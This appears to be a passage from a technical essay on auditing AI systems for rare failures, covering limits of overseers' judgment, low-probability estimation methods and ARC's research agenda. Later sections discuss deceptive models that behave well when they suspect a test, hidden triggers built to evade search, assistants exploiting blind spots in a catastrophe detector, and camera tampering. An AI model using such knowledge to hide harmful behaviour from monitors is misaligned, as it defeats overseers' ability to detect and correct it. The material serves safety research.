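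This bound is about accuracy, and an accurate judge may still be uninformative. The code reviewer's flags carry no information anywhere in the stream, yet a hardcore region can cover at most a fifth of it, because approving everything is right 90% of the time. At p = 10⁻⁷, approving everything is right 99.99999% of the time, so accuracy is almost no evidence of whether an overseer can recognise a failure.

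### What the lemma says about rare failures

The lemma also becomes harder to use as δ falls. The 2026 version by Casacuberta and colleagues uses 1/(ε²δ²) calls. With ε = 0.1, that is 40,000 calls at δ = 0.05 and 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) at δ = 10⁻⁶. To conclude anything about single verdicts from the lemma in the second case, someone would first have to know that no formula combining 100 trillion verdicts could identify the bad outputs.

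This growth comes from one proof, and other proofs avoid it. Those with committees of log(1/δ)/ε² judges need only about 1,400 calls at δ = 10⁻⁶, and their lower density hardly matters when the region is a few millionths of the stream. The full density can also be reached with an increase in judge size that does not depend on δ. Holenstein's *Key Agreement from Weak Bit Agreement* strengthened the lemma for a problem in cryptography, and Maurer and Tessaro's *A Hardcore Lemma for Computational Indistinguishability* states his version with explicit constants. In the notation used here, the judges in F′ have to be 8b/ε² times as large as those in F, where b is the number of random bits that determine an output. For ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, the factor is 8 million. The proof by Blanc and colleagues that some loss is unavoidable covers only regions that take up a fixed share of all outputs, so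 it does not show how large the loss has to be for rare failures.

More seriously, the lemma's assumption becomes easy to satisfy. Suppose one output in a million is bad, and a warning sign appears in 90% of bad outputs and 0.1% of good ones. Judges have no other way to tell bad outputs from good ones. An overseer who flags every output with the sign has s = 0.9 and φ = 0.001, so her J is 0.899, which is excellent. Yet her flag raises the probability that an output is bad only from one in a million to about one in 1,100.

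But the overseer is wrong about 0.1% of outputs, almost all of them false alarms, while the judge who approves everything is wrong about only 0.0001%. Since even a flagged output is probably good, no rule based on the warning sign has a lower error rate than approving everything. The question is therefore as hard as it can be at this base rate, with δ = p, and a hardcore region exists. It contains all the bad outputs and an equal number of good ones, 90% of which also have the warning sign. The overseer's J is zero on this region because the sign is as common among its good outputs as among its bad ones. In an actual spot-check, most good outputs lack the sign, so her flags are very useful.

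When failures are rare, a hardcore region in the ordinary sense may mean only that false alarms outnumber real failures. This is true of most overseers at a low enough base rate, so such a region does not show that the overseer is poor.

The partition version in Casacuberta and colleagues' 2024 paper has a related weakness, because its margin grows as bad outputs become rarer. If one output in 10,000 in a piece is bad, the margin is about 5,000ε. A margin of 1/2 permits perfect accuracy, so the result rules nothing out unless ε is below 10⁻⁴. A margin of 0.01 requires ε = 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the partition may then have roughly 500,000 pieces.

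The guarantee can also miss rare failures because it covers only pieces above a chosen minimum size γ. The smaller pieces can together make up about γ/ε of the outputs. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 10⁻⁵, for instance, these exempt pieces can contain one output in a thousand, so if only one output in 10,000 is bad, every failure could be in an exempt piece. When the 2024 paper uses the partition to recover the original lemma, it also discards pieces whose minority label has a share below εδ. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the cutoff is 0.5%, so a piece with one bad output in 10,000 is discarded.

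### Giving bad and good outputs equal weight

The ordinary lemma works poorly in an important case, where a common kind of output is nearly always fine but its few failures look just like the rest. Suppose an AI tool writes database queries for a company, and one query in 10,000 returns wrong totals. Some of the faulty queries use an outdated date function that a reviewer would notice, but others look like any sound query. The lemma can give an unjudgeable region of at most about two queries in 10,000, although a reviewer may be unable to judge a large part of the stream.

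The remedy is to apply the lemma to a different distribution. Imagine a mixture in which half the queries are faulty and half are sound, with each half distributed as it is in ordinary use. On this mixture, a judge's error rate is

(1 − s)/2 + φ/2 = (1 − J)/2.

Approving everything is now wrong half the time, so it no longer forces the hardness to be low. The hardness of the mixture for F′, written δ′, equals (1 − J*)/2, where J* is the largest advantage of any judge in F′. If J* is 0.6, then δ′ is 0.2. Neither J* nor δ′ depends on how rare the faulty queries are.

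By the lemma, the mixture contains a region of density 2δ′ on which no judge in F is right more than 1/2 + ε of the time. About half of the region is faulty, and each kind of query makes up half the mixture, so the region contains a fraction of about 2δ′ of both the faulty and the sound queries. With δ′ = 0.2, that is 40% of each. If the scores are calibrated, the explicit construction by Casacuberta and colleagues gives bad and good outputs equal weight within each group of outputs with the same score, so the region's split between faulty and sound can be almost exactly even.

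In ordinary use, the region still contains 40% of the faulty queries and 40% of the sound ones, so it contains 40% of all queries, and only one in 10,000 queries in the region is faulty. The catch rate s depends only on the faulty queries in the region, and the false-alarm rate φ only on the sound ones. Changing the proportions of faulty and sound queries therefore changes neither rate, and J on the region is still at most about 2ε. A judge who approves everything there is right 99.99% of the time, but no judge in F can tell which queries are faulty much better than chance.

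Maurer and Tessaro prove a published counterpart of this result in their work on pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random string into a longer one that should look random. They show that if no judge of limited size can tell two distributions apart with an advantage above J*, then each distribution has a part, with probability about 1 − J*, such that smaller judges can barely tell the two parts apart. With J* = 0.6, each part has probability 0.4, as in the query example. Their theorem assumes that an efficient computation can sample from both distributions. The direct argument from the lemma does not need this assumption, because the 2024 paper by Casacuberta and colleagues states the lemma for any distribution.

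Maurer and Tessaro compare their theorem with the case of a judge with unlimited power, whose best possible advantage equals the statistical distance between the two distributions. This distance is 1 for queries, since no query is both faulty and sound. An unlimited judge would therefore have J = 1 and could judge the whole stream. The 40% region exists only because the judges in F are limited, and a stronger class of judges may have a smaller region or none.

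Equal weighting also gives a sensible answer for the overseer with the warning sign. She errs on about 5% of the mixture, so δ′ is at most about 0.05 for any class F′ that includes her. The region where judges are at chance can therefore contain at most about 10% of the outputs of each kind. The ordinary lemma put every bad output in the region, including those she could recognise.

The partition version improves in the same way. Its limit on J, when applied directly to a piece with one faulty query in 10,000 and ε = 0.01, is about 100, which excludes nothing because J never exceeds 1. If the auditor builds the partition on the mixture instead, the same piece may be half faulty by the mixture's weights. The limit is then 0.04, and it also holds for the piece in ordinary use. The 2024 paper applies multicalibration to a half-and-half mixture of two sets for a different purpose, in its version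 of the dense model theorem.

With equal weighting, the number of calls no longer depends on p. For ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.2, the formula 1/(ε²δ′²) gives 250,000 calls, whether one query in ten is faulty or one in ten billion. However, δ′ remains difficult to establish. A test set with 1,000 faulty queries would require about 10 million queries from ordinary use and someone who could recognise the faults. Even then, testing judges would give only an upper limit on δ′, as with δ.

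### Both limits in one sample

Suppose a reviewer in F reads 1,000 of the tool's queries, with p = 10⁻⁴ and δ′ = 0.2. About 400 of them come from the region where she can barely tell faulty queries from sound ones. But the whole sample contains only 0.1 faulty queries on average, and only 0.04 from that region. If she finds nothing wrong, the most likely explanation is that the sample contained no faulty queries, so the failure is sampling-limited for this sample.

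Increasing the sample to 75,000 queries would turn the company's sampling-limited failure into a judgment-limited one. About 30,000 queries would come from the region, including an average of three faulty ones, with a 95% chance of at least one. With ε = 0.01, her J in the region is at most about 0.02, so if she flags 5% of sound queries, she flags at most about 7% of faulty ones. On average, the region would therefore produce about 1,500 false alarms and at most about 0.2 true flags.

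The total number of flags doesn't help her either. Even if she knew her false-alarm rate exactly, she would have to review about 48 billion queries from the region for the faulty ones to raise the total by twice its usual fluctuation.

The larger sample may still be worth having, because it also contains four or five faulty queries from outside the region, and a reviewer might find most of those. But the company might then fix the outdated date function, see no more confirmed faults in the next audit, and conclude that the tool is sound, even though the 40% of faults that look like ordinary queries would still be there.

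### Is the difference only one of degree?

One might object that the distinction is unnecessary because judgment-limited and sampling-limited failures are perhaps just two ways for ps to be small. The chance of at least one true flag depends on p and s only through this product, so halving the base rate has the same effect as halving the catch rate, and the product varies continuously.

The objection holds for a large range of cases. If someone can confirm each flag and the overseer has an independent chance of catching each bad output, detection depends only on the product of p and s. A failure with p = 10⁻³ and s = 0.1 does not clearly belong to either type. The boundary of the sampling-limited type also depends on the budget, since a failure that is unlikely to appear in 1,000 draws may be likely to appear in 10 million.

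Two audits can have the same ps and very different results. Suppose in one audit p is 10⁻⁴ and the overseer is perfect. In another, p is 0.1 and the overseer flags good and bad outputs at the same rate, one in a thousand. In both audits ps is 10⁻⁴, and 30,000 reviews give a 95% chance of at least one true flag. The perfect overseer raises about three flags, all of them true. The other overseer sees 3,000 bad outputs and flags about three, along with about 27 good ones. She would have raised about 30 flags even if the system had produced no bad outputs.

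J is 1 in one audit and 0 in the other. When J is 0, no number of reviews is enough to estimate p. A low base rate does not have this effect, because for any p above zero, a large enough sample will probably contain a bad output. If p is 0, no sample will contain one, but there are also no failures for the audit to miss.

*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) has a theorem that helps make the break at J = 0 precise for a judge who examines k outputs together. For two streams, one with bad outputs and one without, the theorem provides a stand-in for each stream that a limited judge looking at a single output can tell from the original with an advantage of at most ε. With k outputs, the limited judge's advantage in telling the original streams apart is then at most an unlimited judge's advantage in telling the stand-ins apart with k outputs, plus kε.

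Given enough outputs, an unlimited judge can tell the two stand-ins apart unless they are identical. If they are identical, the limited judge's advantage on k outputs from the original streams is at most kε. Because this bound grows with k, it reaches 1 at 100 outputs when ε = 0.01, and the theorem then rules nothing out. Proving that a failure would stay hidden from a judge who examined 1,000 outputs together would require ε well below 0.001.

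The hardcore lemma has a similar limitation, because it shows only that J is at most about 2ε, not that it is zero. An overseer inside a hardcore region may therefore have a very small advantage, which an enormous sample could in principle reveal. In the query example that sample was 48 billion reviews, so the difference from J = 0 doesn't matter to the company in practice. J may be exactly zero for a flaw that a reviewer has never learned to recognise and that leaves no other trace.

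### Four cases

There are four cases, because the sample may or may not contain bad outputs and, separately, the overseer's verdicts may or may not be informative. Each sample in the table has 1,000 outputs.

| Case | Example | Effect of more samples | Effect of a better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs in the sample, informative judge | One summary in 50 misquotes its source, and the reviewer checks the quotations | A more precise estimate of the base rate | Fewer missed failures and false alarms |
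| Bad outputs in the sample, uninformative judge (judgment-limited) | One code change in ten has a security flaw that the reviewer can't recognise | More flags that carry no information | Can find the roughly 100 flawed changes already in the sample |
| No bad outputs in the sample, informative judge (sampling-limited) | One answer in a million is plainly dangerous | A higher chance of detection, reaching 95% at about 3 million reviews | None, because the sample contains nothing to recognise |
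| No bad outputs in the sample, uninformative judge (both limits) | One query in 10,000 is faulty and looks like a sound one | Faulty queries enter the sample, but the reviewer does not recognise them | None until the sample is large enough to contain a faulty query |

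## Estimating failures too rare to be sampled

Low-probability estimation aims to measure a one-in-a-million failure with far fewer runs of the model than the 3 million or so that a spot-check needs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem for a model M, a specified distribution D of inputs and a formal yes-or-no property C of outputs. C(M(x)) is 1 if the model's output on input x has the property and 0 if it does not. The task is to estimate

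Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

when this probability is far below 1/n and there is only enough computing power for about n runs. Plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero, whether the true rate was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

This probability is the base rate p of a spot-check. A computer can check C exactly, so the problem assumes perfect judgment (s = 1 and φ = 0). This is the reverse of the situation in the hardcore lemma.

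The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, calls C a catastrophe detector. C can be complex. For example, Wu and Hilton suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 ends its reply with YES when asked whether the code contains bugs. An estimate based on that definition would be of how often GPT-4 answers YES, which may differ from how often the code contains bugs.

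A failure that never appears in testing can still matter. A deployed system may process far more inputs than anyone tests, and the inputs may change. A trigger that appears in one in a billion ordinary prompts becomes common once users learn about it and type it deliberately.

### Importance sampling

One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution D′ that favours the failure, then corrects for having done so. If D(x) and D′(x) are the probabilities of input x under the two distributions, then

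Pr[C(M(x)) = 1 for x from D] = E[C(M(x)) · D(x)/D′(x) for x from D′],

where E stands for the average. An input that D′ produces a thousand times as often as D counts for a thousandth as much.

Suppose the assistant gives its dangerous answer only to inputs that contain a certain phrase. The phrase appears in one input in 100,000, and a tenth of those inputs trigger the failure, so p is one in a million. An auditor who knows about the phrase draws 1,000 inputs, half of which contain it. About 50 of those 500 inputs trigger the failure. Each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is 50 × 2 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. Drawing inputs at their normal frequency would take many millions of runs to estimate p as precisely.

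The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if the search misses a trigger. Suppose a second trigger, unrelated to the phrase, affects one ordinary input in 100,000. The true rate is then 11 in a million. But the auditor's 500 ordinary inputs have only a 0.5% chance of including the second trigger, so the estimate will almost always be near one in a million, about eleven times too low. If the sample does include it, a single hit adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is far too much. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, but an auditor who runs it once will probably get the low figure and see no sign of a problem.

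Wu and Hilton built two importance samplers for small language models. They studied a harmless stand-in for failure, in which the model chooses a particular target token (a word or piece of a word) as the next one. The model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and in this setting it always outputs the token with the highest score. The first sampler makes each input token more or less likely according to how much it raises the target's score on average. It treats each input position separately, so it can miss effects that only a combination of tokens produces, such as a target that scores highly only when the last two input tokens match.

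The second sampler can find such combinations. It starts with one input and repeatedly proposes replacing a single token, using the model's gradients (how the target's score responds to small changes) to choose promising replacements. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm accepts or rejects each proposal so that the random walk spends more time on inputs with a high target score. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from a method for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Any method that searches for failures can become an importance sampler if someone can compute the weights.

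### Activation extrapolation

The other family, activation extrapolation, needs no example of the failure. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its activations (the numbers it computes internally), fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how often activations drawn from that distribution would produce the failure.

The simplest version in the experiment looks at the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. It fits a bell curve to the gaps observed on ordinary inputs and reads off how often the gap would close. A more ambitious version, quadratic logit decomposition, recombines parts of different activations. Just before the models in the experiment choose a token, they hold a list of 512 numbers from which they calculate all the scores. The method proceeds as follows:

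1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the list of numbers for each.
2. Rescale the lists so that the numbers in them are uncorrelated, and choose a direction that strongly favours the target token.
3. Split each list into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine the a from every input with the b from every input, which gives n² synthetic lists.
5. Report the share of synthetic lists for which the target token would have the highest score.

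Suppose the target wins only when a and b are both unusually large, and each is that large for one input in 10,000. If the two are independent, the target wins once in 100 million inputs. A sample of 65,536 inputs will probably contain no such case, but it will contain six or seven inputs with a large a and about as many with a large b. Pairing every a with every b gives about 43 winning combinations out of 4.3 billion, which is the correct rate of 10⁻⁸. After sorting the a values, a computer can quickly count how many of them would win with each b, without checking every pair.

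The gain depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the event. If both matter equally, the method needs about 1/√p samples, or 10,000 for an event with p = 10⁻⁸. If only part a matters, recombining doesn't help and the method needs 100 million samples, the same as plain sampling.

The method also assumes that a and b are independent, but the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. Two uncorrelated quantities can still be more or less likely than independent ones to take extreme values together. Wu and Hilton found that with far more than 65,536 samples, the method improved but levelled off while still less accurate than importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption, since the extra samples should have removed the error from an uneven split.

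### Results on small language models

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers, the type of neural network used in most language models, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. They drew the inputs from eight distributions, including hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish text and fragments of Python code. To measure the true rates, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They chose 256 target tokens with true rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ for each model and distribution, although one distribution had fewer suitable tokens for two of the models.

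Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶, or 65,536, model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would find nothing for nearly all of the tokens, so Wu and Hilton represented it by the best single number to guess for every token. To score an estimate p̂ of a true rate p, they used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio between the two numbers. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

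| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both families beat plain sampling, though the bell curve barely did. Importance sampling was the best for every model. The random walk did better than the other sampler on the two larger models, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and stopped changing them before testing on the other four. The results were similar, so they probably did not tune the methods to the test.

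The estimates were still rough. The best loss for the 4-layer model, 1.48, is what a method would get by overestimating every rate about elevenfold. Accuracy also varied widely across input distributions. On the 4-layer model, the random walk had a loss of 0.55 on one distribution of structured prompts but 2.08 on hexadecimal characters, where the constant guess had a loss of 2.48.

The setting was much easier than an audit. The input tokens were independent, which is never true of real prompts, and the event was a single token, which a developer could filter out. Harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens and may involve a series of actions in the outside world.

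### Splitting a rare event into levels

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied an older technique, multilevel splitting, to the same models and target tokens. Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. If half of all cases pass a first level, half of those pass a second, and so on, about one case in a billion passes thirty levels.

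The method works on the model's activations. It scores each one by the target token's lead over its strongest competitor, which is negative for almost all ordinary inputs. It starts with a population of activations, sets a level that some of them exceed, discards the rest and copies those that remain. It then changes the copies at random to make them varied again, rejecting any change that takes the score below the level. It repeats these steps with higher levels until the lead reaches zero. The estimate is the product of the shares of activations that passed each level.

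The random moves follow a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to ordinary activations. They chose one that makes extreme values more likely than a bell curve does, because bell curves did about five times worse in their tuning runs. The estimate therefore depends on how well the fitted distribution describes extremes that nobody has observed. The distribution also treats the rescaled numbers as independent, the same assumption that causes problems for quadratic logit decomposition. Some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible input.

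Which method performed best depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, level splitting beat all the earlier methods on the 1- and 4-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the 2-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, as they do in the Itakura–Saito loss, quadratic logit decomposition did better than level splitting because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu suggest that it may be reasonable to use a method that overestimates when auditing for catastrophic failures. That makes sense if a false alarm only leads to more testing, but less sense if it stops a useful system from being released.

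Importance sampling also looks weaker in their comparison. For the rarest tokens, it often finds no examples and returns an estimate of zero, which has infinite Itakura–Saito loss. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu left the estimates as they were and used a loss that stays finite at zero. The success of importance sampling in the original experiment therefore seems partly due to an adjustment that an auditor couldn't make, because the true rates are what the auditor is trying to estimate.

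The true rates are uncertain for the rarest tokens. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four examples, so the standard error is almost half the rate. Parulekar and Liu found this noise to be small compared with the methods' own errors. They also stress that their evidence comes only from models with one to four layers, and that such an estimate does not guarantee safety.

Other recent work studies more realistic outputs. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that estimates how often a model gives a harmful reply when asked the same question many times. The method alters the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then reweights those replies to recover the original model's rate. This needs far fewer samples than asking the unaltered model, but it only accounts for randomness in the replies to one question, not for how rarely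 a question that triggers harm comes up.

### Estimation without a trigger

Activation extrapolation did worse than importance sampling in the main experiment, but ARC has continued to look for methods that don't search for examples. One reason is that an output's probability can be easy to estimate even when inputs that produce it are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is infeasible, but because the function behaves much like a random one, the probability of that string is about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

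Another reason is the possibility of deception. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) considers a harmful system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If such a system is good at recognising tests, a search may never find an input that exposes it. ARC argues that the system would still have a small chance of mistaking a test for the real opportunity, and that this chance would be far larger than a harmless system's chance of causing a catastrophe by accident. A rough estimate could then be enough to tell the two apart.

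A third motive is to reduce failures through training. If developers can calculate an estimate from a model's parameters, they can adjust the parameters to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, as developers already do in adversarial training. Training to lower an estimate that doesn't require finding bad inputs could reduce failures that adversarial training never finds.

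ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing a model's structure helps. Suppose C is 1 only if the output meets three independent conditions, each of which holds once in a million outputs. The probability of failure is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a failure, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million runs in total.

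The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, and the estimate would be a trillion times too low. ARC's 2024 post describes how easily a method can miss such a connection. Suppose one layer of a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer calculates it again and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but a method that summarises each layer before moving on to the next, and can't follow the function itself, will treat the answers as two independent coin tosses and estimate that they match half the time.

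### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. ARC first states it roughly as follows. For every type of network there is an estimator, and for every network of that type there is an explanation of its structure that is not much longer than the network's list of parameters. For every n, the estimator can use the explanation to calculate the network's average output in about the time that n runs would take, with a squared error no larger than that of n random samples.

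In this simplified version, the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC's full version prevents this by giving the network a second input, the context, and requiring the estimator to do as well as sampling on average over random contexts, since a short explanation can't contain the answer for every context.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that ARC has not defined formally. The main idea is that it may not assume that untried inputs resemble those it has tried. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to about 0.0001, to account for those 100 inputs, unless the explanation gave a reason to expect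 the same output elsewhere. This seems perverse for an ordinary network, but it prevents a system from getting a low failure estimate merely by behaving well on the inputs that somebody tests.

For rare failures, an estimator can meet the error condition by always answering zero. If a failure has probability p, the squared error of n random samples is about p/n, while that of always answering zero is p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/n. With p = 10⁻⁹ and n = 65,536, it is about 15,000 times smaller. An estimator could therefore match sampling on every rare failure and still give an auditor no information. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point with a combination lock that almost never opens. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives them so much structure.

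ARC's results so far mostly concern random problems. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several, including estimating the number of solutions to random logical formulas. ARC also has an algorithm that calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer in wide neural networks with random parameters. On average over such networks, it needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy. According to Parulekar and Liu, it can also outperform sampling on low-probability events in these networks. ARC has since set up a public contest to improve the algorithm.

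A trained network differs from a random one in exactly the respects that matter to an auditor. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, describes the intended procedure, which is to watch a model during training, record structure as it forms, and use the record to improve an estimator that already works for random networks. The researcher says ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of the second step, recording structure.

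### Triggers that are hard to find

Some probabilities are hard to calculate by any method. ARC illustrates this with a model that behaves catastrophically exactly when its input solves a particular logical puzzle. The input assigns true or false to each variable in a list of clauses, and it solves the puzzle if it satisfies every clause. Each clause gives three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true". The probability of failure is therefore the share of possible assignments that satisfy every clause.

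Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can always determine whether such a formula has a satisfying assignment, or even approximate the number of satisfying assignments in general. If they are right, no efficient estimator can be accurate for every model. Efficient searches for failures can't succeed on every model either, because cryptography makes it possible to build triggers that they cannot find.

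A reasonable guess may still be possible. A random assignment satisfies a clause about three different variables with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of values breaks it. If the clauses were independent, the probability of satisfying all of them would be 7/8 raised to the number of clauses. For ARC's small example, which has three clauses and five variables, this gives 67%. The true figure is 20 assignments out of 32, or 62.5%. The guess is too high because independence implies that some assignments break more than one clause, and in this example none do.

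For larger formulas, the guess can be badly wrong about a single formula even though it is exactly right on average. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the guess is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵. No formula of this size can have that rate, because the true rate is either zero or at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10⁻³¹), the probability of picking any one assignment. Almost all random formulas of this size have no satisfying assignment, but a few have one or more, and the average rate over all of them equals the guess. The guess is therefore a sensible estimate for someone who knows only that the formula is random.

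Suppose a developer first picks an assignment and then writes 600 clauses that it satisfies. The model then has a trigger, and its failure rate is at least 8 × 10⁻³¹, about 50,000 times the estimate. A person might mistake the finished formula for a random one unless they had watched the developer write it.

ARC aims for probability estimates that use all the information that went into making the model, though it does not expect them all to be accurate. If training produced a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe, then training somehow selected for that behaviour. Training is a computation of limited size, and a second computation running alongside it might record what training selected and why. ARC turned this idea into a stricter form of the matching sampling principle, which allows at most about as much time for finding the explanation as for training the model. This would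 roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

Watching a model's training may be necessary as well as helpful. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. *A Mike's-Eye View*, by an ARC researcher, concludes that analysing a finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, because its parameters might be scrambled in this way.

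### The dispute over feasibility

David Matolcsi worked at ARC for just over a year. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, his series of posts on the forum LessWrong, explains why he had become sceptical of its research. ARC recommends the series to readers who want to understand the objections. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi writes that good estimation looks "extremely hard, potentially impossible".

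Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from a dictionary, to write a reply of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you". The question meets Wu and Hilton's definition, since the inputs have a precise distribution and a computer can check the ending. But a reply could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and Matolcsi doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there, which no analysis of the model can reveal.

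Real inputs cause a similar problem. Suppose a model fails on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and each property appears in two of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, the failure rate would be 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones, and this correlation comes from the people, so studying the model won't reveal it. If the three properties always occurred together, the rate would be one in 5,000.

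According to Matolcsi, ARC usually replies that the estimates only have to be as good as what the model, or the process that trained it, "knows". If the model has learned that unkindness and untruth go together, an estimator should find that knowledge in its parameters. If the model hasn't learned this, it can't exploit the correlation, so an estimator that misses the correlation won't miss a deliberate plan as a result.

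Matolcsi thinks this position is reasonable but doubts that it is useful. For accidental failures, he expects that a model usually doesn't know, in any sense, how often something will trigger one, so an estimate that only matches the model's knowledge would help little. For deliberate failures, he finds the standard unclear. After a year at ARC, he still couldn't explain what it would mean to know as much as the training process about the probability of that ChatGPT reply. A scheming model might have an explicit estimate of when its opportunity will come, but getting it to reveal that estimate is the older problem of extracting what a model knows and won't say, and he doesn't see how calculating with distributions of activations would help.

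He also describes a trigger that even an accurate estimator would miss. A model might behave well until it sees the prime factors of a particular huge number, which nobody can calculate today but somebody eventually will. Any distribution of test inputs that people could build now would give the correct factors a tiny probability. The estimated failure rate would be correct for that distribution but far too low once the factors are known. ARC acknowledges this problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

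Despite his criticism, he considers simpler estimates promising as a training signal, where the number doesn't have to be accurate as long as lowering it makes the model safer. Training might still lower the estimate without reducing the danger, so the estimator has to be reliable on the inputs that matter.

Since Matolcsi wrote, ARC's algorithm for random networks has shown that a mechanistic method can beat sampling on at least one kind of neural network. A researcher who had returned to ARC commented on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* in 2026 that ARC's answers to most of his questions had become clearer and easier to disprove, though not necessarily more comforting. The algorithm does not settle the main disagreement, which is about trained models. For these, ARC's standard requires a record of what training has put into the model, and nobody has yet produced one for a realistic case.

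An auditor worried about accidents, such as the assistant's dangerous answer, would gain little even if ARC met that standard. Training did not select for the accident, and the model may contain no information about how often users will type the words that cause it. For such failures, importance sampling is the better-tested option, but it works only if someone can find at least a few of the inputs that cause them.

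## When the rare-event estimate depends on an imperfect judge

The experiments on low-probability estimation used events that a computer can check exactly, such as whether a model outputs a particular token. No such test exists for real catastrophes, so an auditor who wants to know how often a model would cause one has to use a detector with its own catch rate and false-alarm rate. The auditor can then estimate only how often the detector fires.

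ARC's 2024 post on tail risk illustrates this problem with an imaginary AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. The assistant's developers want it never to suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. ARC reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must not happen even once, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is not catastrophic in this sense.

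ARC assumes that the developers have the resources to run the detector C during training but not on every action the assistant suggests afterwards. Blocking an action in an emergency could also be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative. The developers therefore want to know before release how often C would fire.

### Two requirements for the detector

The detector C must have a reasonable chance of catching anything the assistant does that people would consider a catastrophe. It must also be possible to build a useful assistant that almost never triggers C. In the notation of spot-checks, s must be above zero for every catastrophic act, and φ must be tiny on the outputs of a harmless model. ARC says it does not know how to build a detector with these properties.

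Its default plan is to use a weaker AI model that the developers trust and give it several advantages. The weaker model could have more time than the assistant, question the assistant about each part of a plan and look for contradictions in the answers, and run experiments to check for side effects. It could also flag any part of a plan it doesn't understand. This raises the catch rate but may also raise the false-alarm rate, because a stronger engineer's good plan will often contain parts a weaker engineer can't follow.

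ARC describes two ways the plan could fail. A much more capable assistant might suggest an action that the weaker model does not recognise as catastrophic. Or some harmless actions might set off the detector, much as carefully chosen changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it.

ARC's central claim is that the method can work even if C fails to recognise most catastrophes. A deceptive assistant, which only pretends to be harmless, is far more likely than a harmless one to suggest a catastrophic action. If C has even a small chance of catching such an action, the deceptive assistant will trigger C more often. Anyone who could estimate the two rates could then tell the assistants apart. But if C has no chance of catching some catastrophic actions, an assistant that knows which ones can be dangerous and still look harmless.

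### The vault example

ARC applies the same reasoning to an older thought experiment, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and people check on the diamond through cameras. If training rewards the AI whenever the cameras show the diamond, tampering with the cameras earns the same reward as protecting the diamond. The developers have no examples of sophisticated tampering, so they can't train the AI to prevent it.

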